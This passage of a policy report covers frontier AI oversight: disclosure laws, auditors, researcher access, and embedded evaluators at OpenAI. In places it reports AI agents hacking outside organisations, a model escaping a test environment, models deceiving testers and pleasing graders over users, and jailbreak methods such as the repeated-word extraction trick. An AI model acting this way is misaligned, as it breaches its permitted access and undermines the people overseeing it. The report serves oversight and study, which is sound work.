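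Laboratories can also measure lead in water by a standard method, so a violation means the same thing in two towns, whereas two AI companies can assess the same risk with different tests and describe the results in their own words. The 7D effect is plausible for AI where a rule prescribes the measurement, but the General Motors case is the closer precedent where a rule requires only an assessment.

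### Checking what companies say

A regulator also needs a way to check whether the documents are true. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that SB 53 has no systematic means of verifying compliance. Enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi's report describes the approach behind SB 53 as letting government verify what companies say, but it also urges California to strengthen its system for evaluating models. California can fine a large developer for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but it has no routine inspection that would uncover one.

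New York gave its regulator more power to make rules than California did. California's final bill dropped the attorney general's power to write rules and left the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's DIGIT can write rules itself, and the act invites it to consider further reporting requirements, including making developers send it their frameworks. DIGIT has few staff so far, having made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). New York's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November and was still hiring for it.

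The EU has the strongest tool in Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission send a provider a request for information, a formal demand for specified documents or data. The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring the request or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that the Commission did not publish the full list.

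Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to test and secure their models and reduce risks. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the AI Act's scientific panel in October that the requests covered three topics. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin, Virkkunen also mentioned outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, describes parallel requests on copyright and transparency, aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published the required summary of their training data.

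A request of this kind improves on a standing duty to disclose because the official chooses the question. A company might state in its framework that it isolates its test environments. An official could ask it for a list of every test environment that has had a route to the internet since May, with the name of the person who approved each one. The company cannot answer that with a general assurance, and an investigator could later compare the answer with the logs. By sending the same question to 30 companies, the official can also see which answers are much less detailed than the rest.

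Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. The investigation covers the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the AI Office turned to formal requests because the documents each company had volunteered did not contain enough information.

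Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these events, because it excludes research done before a model goes on the market. If the exclusion applies, the AI Office can demand the documents on a model the developer sells, but perhaps not the records of the test from which another model escaped. Those records would help most. The state laws have no such exclusion.

Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, writes that the AI Office was very cooperative before August but now expects providers to have finished preparing. They should have checked whether their models carry systemic risk, drafted the documentation, and either signed the Code or complied in some other way. His firm has a commercial interest in providers taking the requests seriously, but the fines make this good advice anyway. Providers could also learn from the two incident cases, in which a voluntary disclosure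 did not settle the matter. Outsiders cannot yet judge how informative the providers' answers were, because the answers go to the AI Office and not to the public.

American officials can make similar demands under older powers, without a new AI law. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). But the agency is investigating harm to consumers, a focus poorly suited to cases such as a model breaking into another company's servers during a test.

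### Auditors and whistleblowers

Large developers in Illinois will need an independent audit every year from 2028. Its value will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which they assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

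This is better evidence for outside scrutiny than the water study, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. Illinois could copy most of the design by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a levy on developers. Rechecking the auditors' work would be harder, because a second team can take another reading from the same chimney, but two teams may disagree about whether a developer's risk assessment was adequate.

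Employees can report what an auditor never sees, such as an assessment that a manager rewrote. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found an alarming log would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and contractors have even less protection. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there also depend on general labour law.

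The EU's AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, along with channels for complaints and for companies that build on other firms' models. There are no public figures on how many people have used these protections. California's attorney general will publish anonymised figures every year from 2027, but a low number could mean either that little is wrong or that employees are afraid to report.

Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that protection alone has a modest effect. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in healthcare, where they can receive a share of the money recovered if they expose fraud against the government, and 14 per cent in other industries. Casper and colleagues want AI laws to offer whistleblowers incentives as well as protection, but SB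 53 offers no reward.

### What outsiders inferred from one disclosure

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, though no law required it to. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same sample of its own code.

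In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. From 2022 until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Outsiders could see from one table of numbers that something at OpenAI had changed, and roughly when.

They could not see what. AI may have begun to speed up AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that a backlog explains the data just as well. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research to models released over five or six months.

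A rough check using the published slopes suggests that gw's explanation, a two-year backlog, could account for the faster progress, though it may still be wrong. Six months at the new rate reduces the loss by 0.078. At the old rate, two missing years would account for 0.044 of that and six ordinary months for another 0.011, leaving about 0.023 unexplained. But the missing years would also have lowered the old rate. If OpenAI made all its earlier progress in half the time, its real pace was nearer 0.044 a year, and the backlog alone would be worth 0.088, more than the whole reduction. More models over the next year would help show whether the faster pace lasts or ends once the backlog runs out.

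The figure also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. METR suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), this might explain why the loss broke its trend while two capability indexes did not.

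Anthropic replied to OpenAI by publishing its own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents the curve and the drawbacks of the measure. OpenAI tested its models on private code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement or compare its loss with another company's. A regulator could fix this by keeping a secret sample of text and requiring every large developer to report its models' loss on it. Developers would have to run the test without keeping the sample, perhaps on the regulator's machines, because the text might otherwise end up in the next model's training data.

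### Reporting how far AI automates AI research

The dispute over OpenAI's losses would be easier to settle if the company also reported how much of its research was done by AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The concern is that AI that improves AI could advance faster than people can check it. Kaplan writes that companies must avoid such self-improvement without human oversight, and Ziosi lists it among the challenges California will have to respond to.

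The choice of measure matters because the most obvious one, the share of coding done by AI, is misleading. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the coding at a company and coding takes up 40 per cent of research time. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would still take 64 per cent as long as before. It would go about 1.6 times as fast, not ten times as the 90 per cent might suggest. A company could alarm people by reporting the 90 per cent or reassure them by reporting that humans still direct every project, and either report would be true.

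More useful reports would cover the share of research computing that AI agents control, the share of experiments they start without a person's approval, and how much of their work a person reviews before it affects a new model. Developers could also repeat a fixed set of research tasks each year, with and without AI, and report the time saved. All of these measures need common definitions, because otherwise a company could count a click on "approve" as review.

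New York may not need a new law for this. Developers already have to assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and DIGIT could use its rule-making power to add questions about research. It is uncertain whether that power covers such questions, because the extra reporting must serve "safety and transparency consistent with" the act's purpose, which is mainly to prevent catastrophes. The pace of research seems relevant to preventing catastrophes, but a developer might disagree.

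### Trade secrets, free speech and computing thresholds

Developers can reasonably object that disclosure helps their competitors. The state laws let them black out trade secrets and security details in published documents if they describe the nature of each omission, give a reason and keep the full version for five years. This protects trade secrets, but the company decides what counts as one. Sending the full version to the regulator in confidence, as the EU Code requires, is better if the regulator can keep it safe. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that New York could share such reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

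OpenAI's publication of its loss data also shows that a company can put other aims ahead of secrecy. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who acknowledged that publishing the data gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. If a company says a figure is too sensitive to disclose, a regulator could ask whether any competitor has already published a comparable figure.

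In the United States, a company might argue that these duties violate the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Courts have generally let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, but they are more suspicious of duties to express an opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and similar content. The same court blocked a requirement that websites assess how their products might harm children, even though those assessments went to the state and not the public.

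That second ruling suggests that AI laws could be vulnerable too, because a law that requires risk assessments also makes a company give its view of how its product could do harm. Requiring facts such as the number of operations used in training, or a test's date and score, is much safer legally. The state can respond that developers are describing their own safety practices and choose their own thresholds. But a legislature worried about a challenge should put the facts it most needs in a separate duty, so that they survive if a court strikes down the rest. Requiring specific measurements would also reduce box-ticking, because companies would find it harder to comply with empty prose.

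Thresholds based on computing power are harder to defend. Casper and colleagues are right that under a process rule, a threshold set too low mainly creates paperwork, but they say less about a threshold set too high. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a developer in 2028 could use about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to match a 2026 model trained with 10²⁶. That would be just above the EU's threshold and far below the states'. No state would require a framework for the new model, so state officials would not get the evidence.

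New York closes one gap by counting later training as well as the original run, so a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations crosses the compute threshold if the developer adds 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. But the revenue test creates another gap, because a start-up that has raised billions but sells nothing could train the largest model in the world without having to give the state a framework or a risk assessment.

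A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz prefers loss to computing power as a guide for pacing development, because more efficient training lowers the loss without requiring more operations. But a threshold based on loss alone would not distinguish GPT-4o from o3. A legislature could keep the computing threshold, which developers can check before training begins. It could also let the regulator add any model that reaches a set score on a capability test, or any developer that spends more than a set amount on training. The EU can already add individual models to its systemic-risk class, but the states would have to amend their laws.

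## Giving outside researchers access to models and data

Reports and formal requests give officials a developer's own account of its models. Outside researchers can look for faults that the developer missed or had reasons not to look for, but what they can find depends on their access. Researchers with black-box access can only send questions to a model, while those with white-box access can inspect its weights and internal workings.

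Most kinds of access bring some risk to security or privacy, so an access rule should start from the research question and grant the least access that can answer it. The table lists the least access needed for each of six questions about chatbots and voting.

| Question | Access needed | What it cannot settle | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a voter get a wrong answer today? | Public product | Why the answer is wrong | Very low |
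| Do errors vary by state, language or wording? | Developer interface, through which a program can send thousands of questions | How the finished product would answer | Low, though people who want to abuse a model use the same interface |
| Could the model write convincing false voting instructions? | Version with safeguards removed | How often the safeguards fail in practice | A stolen login would help criminals |
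| Does the model encode the right deadline but give a wrong one? | Internal workings | How people use the model | Theft of the weights, loss of trade secrets |
| Do the errors come from outdated web pages? | Training data | What later training changed | Exposure of personal and copyrighted material |
| How many voters received a wrong answer? | Usage logs | Whether they then missed the vote | Exposure of private conversations |

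### What each kind of access can reveal

Research on public products costs little and can still lead to changes in them. The German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots around state elections in 2024. According to its *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, the group's research substantially improved the safeguards in Microsoft's Copilot against election misinformation in German, but barriers to data access greatly restricted its work on other chatbots.

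A public product can also change during a study. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a test of voter questions in which Google's AI, from about 2 February 2026, stopped writing summaries and returned only lists of links. The change was uneven across topics, so the researchers could not simply split the answers into two samples at that date.

Researchers can run larger experiments through the developer interface. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that when they asked the model behind ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it sometimes began printing passages from its training data. They extracted more than 10,000 such passages with about $200 of queries. They could show that the model had memorised text, but not how much of its training data could be extracted in total.

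When a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, researchers need a version without safeguards to tell whether it could have given the explanation. That version would also be useful to a terrorist, so it should stay on the developer's machines. Testers can publish its scores without publishing its answers.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes an Anthropic experiment on the value of deeper access. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only the developer interface, did not. Only one team lacked deeper access, and the researchers had planted the aim themselves, but the result fits the expectation that some faults are very hard to find from a model's answers alone.

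Training data can contain harmful material that researchers could not confirm by querying a model. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public collection of links to images that developers had used to train image generators. It found more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse, and LAION took the collection offline. Most leading developers do not publish their training data, so outside researchers cannot search it in the same way.

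Usage logs record what people do with a model. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Outside researchers cannot produce or check such an estimate without access to the logs.

Users can be identified from logs even after their names are removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL released 20 million searches by about 650,000 people with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. A safer method is for researchers to send their analysis to the company, which runs it on the logs under supervision and returns only totals for large groups.

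### The test of voting answers

In 2026 testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting. National Public Radio reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that 14 per cent of the answers given in October on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version.

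Both the testers and Anthropic could be right. The web version might put a link to the official election site above an answer that gives the wrong deadline. A tester who marks only the answer would record the same error on both versions, but a voter using the web version would be more likely to notice it. The testers' reply is stronger for judging whether Claude gives wrong answers, while Anthropic's objection matters more for judging whether voters are misled.

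"Comparable" also has to be defined with a number. If testers put 100 questions to each version and about a third of the answers are wrong, the margin of error on the difference between the two error rates is roughly 13 percentage points. The test might well miss an error rate ten points lower in the web version. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 680 questions per version, or fewer if the testers asked both versions the same questions and compared the answers pair by pair.

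The result from the developer interface is still useful, because other companies build products on it. A local newspaper's voting assistant, for example, might run on Claude without the safeguards of Anthropic's website. The testers should report results for the two versions separately. Developers could prevent this kind of dispute by offering researchers a setting that reproduces the finished product.

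Neither version can show how many voters received a wrong answer. The 14 per cent is a share of the testers' questions, which may be harder or easier than the ones voters ask. Only the companies know how many voters asked, and they could publish a count of voting questions by state without releasing any conversations.

### Who controls the gate

Access beyond the public product and the ordinary developer interface usually comes through a contract in which the company picks the researchers, sets the scope and reviews the report. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, sets out what would make such work credible. People with different views on extreme risks from AI support better access. The letter's more than 100 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who warns of such risks, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks governments should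 not act on estimates of them.

Under the letter's proposal, no frontier company could own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with one, and evaluators' pay could not depend on their findings. These conditions don't settle who should qualify. It makes more sense to judge applicants by whether they have disclosed their interests and can protect what they will see than by their degrees or the fame of their employers. A small group may have the best method for finding discrimination, and a well-known laboratory may hope for a contract. Applicants need little security to send more questions through the developer interface, but a great deal to handle an unprotected model.

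The letter also calls for funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering report. A levy on developers, like the one Illinois could use to pay its auditors, would provide such funding. Evaluators who refuse a company's fee may still depend on it for computing power, which limits how many experiments they can run.

The letter would give a company only a limited time to remove material from a report if it threatens intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own principles ask for time to fix problems before publication. The two positions are compatible if there is a deadline. Without one, a company could delay a report for as long as it was still working on a fix.

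### Europe's procedure for vetted researchers

The EU has taken the choice of researchers away from companies in one field. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, for which the threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers have been able to apply for these services' internal data since 29 October 2025. A university team that wanted to know whether a platform's recommendations had spread false voting dates would go through these steps:

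1. The team applies to the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland. It can also apply to its own country's regulator, which gives an initial opinion and forwards the application.
2. The regulator checks that the team belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed its funding and can protect the data. The team must need the data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and must promise to publish its results free of charge.
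3. Within 80 working days, the regulator decides whether to send the platform a reasoned request. The request specifies the data and how the team will get it, for example in a secure online environment.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Either way it has to propose an alternative.
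5. The regulator decides on the change within another 15 days.
6. The team receives the data and publishes. The regulator can end the access if the team stops meeting the conditions.

The platform can object to a request, but it has no say in who the researchers are and cannot veto their conclusions. This is the procedure's main advantage over a private contract. However, the time limits alone allow nearly five months to pass before any data arrives, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model in question. Journalists qualify only if they belong to a research organisation, and Article 40 provides no funding for researchers.

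The Commission first enforced a simpler right in the same article, which lets researchers, including those at nonprofits, use data that is already public on a platform. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Companies that resist sharing public data are likely to dispute requests for internal data too, so regulators need enough staff to handle those disputes.

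The law covers AI only where a designated service uses it. For example, researchers could request records of what the chatbot Grok posts on X, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the same law into how X had deployed Grok. Article 40 does not cover a chatbot that is not part of a designated service, however many people use it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. But even designation would probably not give researchers access to the model itself, because Article 40 gives them a right to data, and it would be hard to interpret "data" as including a copy of the model's weights.

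A version for frontier models could keep the regulator's role but change the timetable. The regulator could approve research teams in advance each year, so that when a new model appears it only has to decide on the specific request. For the voting question, an approved team might ask for counts of election queries and the model's answers to a fixed list of such queries, and receive both within two weeks.

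### Safe harbour and flaw disclosure

Much useful testing happens without any agreement with the developer. The researcher opens an ordinary account and tries to make the model misbehave, which the company's terms of use may forbid. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make a legal promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules on disclosing flaws, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for such testing. Longpre and colleagues also suggested letting universities or other independent bodies decide who gets a protected account, because companies might favour friendly researchers, and providing a way to appeal against suspensions.

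The technical promise may matter more in practice. Few researchers are sued, but an automatic filter can close an account in the middle of an experiment. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was showing in late 2023 that its image generator could produce near-copies of film stills.

A good-faith test and an attack can use the same prompts, so a developer can reasonably ask testers to identify themselves. Registration lets the developer check afterwards that a tester stopped when private data appeared and reported what happened. But people who find a flaw by accident should have legal protection without registering, or they won't report it.

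A company also cannot protect researchers from legal action by others. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but a test for racial bias may not count as security research. In October 2024, American copyright officials declined to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on circumventing technical protections. They were not convinced that the ban was the obstacle to this research. A statute could remove the doubt by protecting researchers who test for safety, security or discrimination.

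In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it to the developer and allows time for a response, but keeps the right to publish. Nasr and colleagues, for example, told OpenAI about the repeated-word trick on 30 August 2023 and published it 90 days later, a common interval in software security.

Reporting flaws is more complicated in AI because one flaw often affects several companies. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of odd characters that overcame the safeguards of open models, and many of the same strings also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and, less often, Claude. A researcher who reported them to only one company would have left the others exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes at every developer that cover more than security bugs, and a shared centre that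 passes reports to everyone affected. Software has had such a centre since 1988, when the American government set one up after the Morris worm.

The deadline is harder to carry over from software to AI. A software company can often correct the faulty code, but an AI developer may only be able to block known versions of a trick. If researchers had to wait for a complete repair before publishing, they might never publish. As with incident reports, it is better to set a fixed period and withhold the dangerous details.

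Companies' own programmes cover parts of this. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given outside researchers free credits for the developer interface. OpenAI's credits go up to $1,000, enough for five studies like Nasr's, but credits only let researchers see what a paying customer can. In 2025 both companies also offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works across many dangerous questions. These bounties pay for flaws a company already worries about, and nobody offers a comparable reward for showing, for example, that a chatbot misleads voters in Arizona.

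### Auditors inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally, and many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo evaluates AI companies' models, so it would gain from more of this work, but the missed warnings at OpenAI in May and June support its argument.

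In September 2026 the idea gained support from the companies. After Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with the same access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. On 28 September more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published a paper warning that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months. They want governments to supervise frontier companies through embedded auditors and to require reports on how far AI has taken over research, according to GovAI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

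The paper explains why a written report might not be enough. Anthropic said that AI systems did 26 per cent of its research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. An auditor inside the company could look at a sample of that work and see what "high-level supervision" meant. Stan (2026) points out in *The window for action may close* that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, so Pachocki's name on the paper did not commit OpenAI to anything.

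Seven weeks later OpenAI announced its first four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess four claims, among them that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's controls and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, has only preliminary agreement.
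- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo Research's team has six people and four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks from early December and published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. These terms allow a fairly exact comparison with the open letter.

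| The open letter's condition | Transluce's published terms |
|---|---|
| Independence | No payment; editorial control; OpenAI supplies computing and must approve each person |
| Several evaluators with different views | Met by the programme as a whole, with four organisations |
| Openness about findings and terms | Terms published; OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; no publication of results on internal-only models |
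| Direct contact with the board | Yes, with a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the full findings |
| Protection from retaliation | Not among the published terms |
| Access like a senior employee's | No; Transluce itself calls its access "not comparable" |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious gap. Transluce will examine at least one such model. If it found that the model regularly deceived its testers, the board committee would learn of it, but Transluce could not tell the public or other developers. A regulator could require an exception that lets evaluators report serious dangers confidentially to a public authority.

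Critics have focused on access to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

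Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. If the logs Apollo can see do not cover that week and OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing but not that a monitor had been off. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of unverified rumors, but it would be fairer if OpenAI had to show Apollo the relevant logs when it declined to confirm an account.

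In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reason for the firings, their colleagues would now hesitate to approach an assessor through a channel that alerts management.

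Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because its partners are credible and no law forces OpenAI to run it, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems fair. Even with more Slack access, the pilot would also differ from what the September paper asked for. The paper describes supervision by policymakers, whereas OpenAI's assessors work under contracts that OpenAI negotiated and need not renew.

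Several proposals would make the role more formal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited time to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. A six-week pilot belongs near the bottom of that scale. The FRONTIER Act, a bill supported in a Fortune article (2026), would have outside experts evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, which would create a market for independent verification. As with Gujarat's pollution auditors, much would depend on whether the companies could choose whom to hire.

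Access doesn't guarantee a good audit either. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor with full access may still be unable to tell whether a model that behaves well has detected that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that auditors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. With a claim such as "no model attempted subversion during internal use", the auditor at least knows which records to search and what finding would prove the claim false.

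### How access goes wrong

Companies sometimes withdraw access after criticism. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform with the help of volunteers. Facebook said it had to do this to protect privacy under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, but the commission replied publicly that the agreement did not require it. Privacy can be a real reason to end a study, so someone other than the company should judge whether it justifies doing so. Under the EU's procedure, the regulator decides when a vetted researcher loses access.

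It is harder to see whether a developer is choosing convenient partners. Prior ties alone prove little, because few organisations can test frontier models and most of them have worked with a leading developer. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI reported unflattering results, including that models can increasingly put satisfying a grader ahead of following users' instructions as training goes on. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. To check for selective choice of partners, a regulator could compare, over several years, how often a developer invites evaluators back after favourable reports and after critical ones.

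Non-disclosure agreements can stop researchers from revealing their ties to a company as well as their findings. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI, which also had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI's contract prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record score on the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for jailbreaks on biological questions also required participants to keep their prompts and findings secret.

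It makes sense to keep working instructions for misuse secret, but hiding who paid for an assessment, what the evaluators asked to see and what the company refused protects only the company. Transluce has said it will publish its requests for further access, OpenAI's answers and how those answers affected its conclusions. A law could require the same disclosures in every outside assessment that a developer cites as evidence of safety.

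## Building public bodies that monitor AI

A public body can repeat the same measurement for years, while outside researchers usually study one model or one question and then move on. Some public bodies can also demand data that no company would give a university. Governments need such bodies to test what models can do, track how people use AI and what happens to them, and summarise the science for officials who don't have time to read it.

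Each job needs a different kind of organisation. Testers need secure computers, expensive specialists and early access to models. An office that tracks how AI is used and the harm it causes needs data from thousands of ordinary employers, most of which have never dealt with an AI developer. A scientific panel can work from published research, but rival governments have to trust its members.

Testing AI models before release doesn't replace monitoring them afterwards. In a Commons debate transcribed by Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds said that the UK AI Security Institute's testing of models before release had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Testers could find out whether a model will make such images, but counting them requires monitoring the service after release.

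| Body | Mandate | Powers | Staff or budget | Recent output | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Test frontier models and research their risks | None over developers | Extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | Letter to the prime minister, 29 November 2026 | Helped prompt a Cabinet committee on AI |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Test models, mainly for security risks; develop voluntary standards | None of its own | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | October 2026 guidance on control incidents, from its parent agency, NIST | OpenAI fixed two flaws CAISI found in 2025 |
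| EU AI Office | Enforce the rules on general-purpose models | Can demand documents, test models and seek fines | More than 125 staff in 2025 | First formal requests to providers, August 2026 | Too early to tell |
| Statistics offices | Measure businesses and jobs | Can often compel employers to answer | Shared with other surveys | Statistics Canada's 2026 study of AI and hiring | A check on claims of broad job losses |
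| Sector regulators, such as the Bank of England | Supervise one industry | Can demand information from firms they supervise | Shared with other supervision | Trial monitoring of agent payments | No published rule change |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise the science for governments | None | More than 100 experts; the UK institute hosts the secretariat | Second edition, February 2026 | First edition shaped the 2025 Singapore Consensus |
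| UN scientific panel on AI | Write a yearly summary without prescribing policy | None | 40 members | First summary planned for a July 2026 meeting in Geneva | Too early to tell |

The clearest effects of testing are small and technical. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day.

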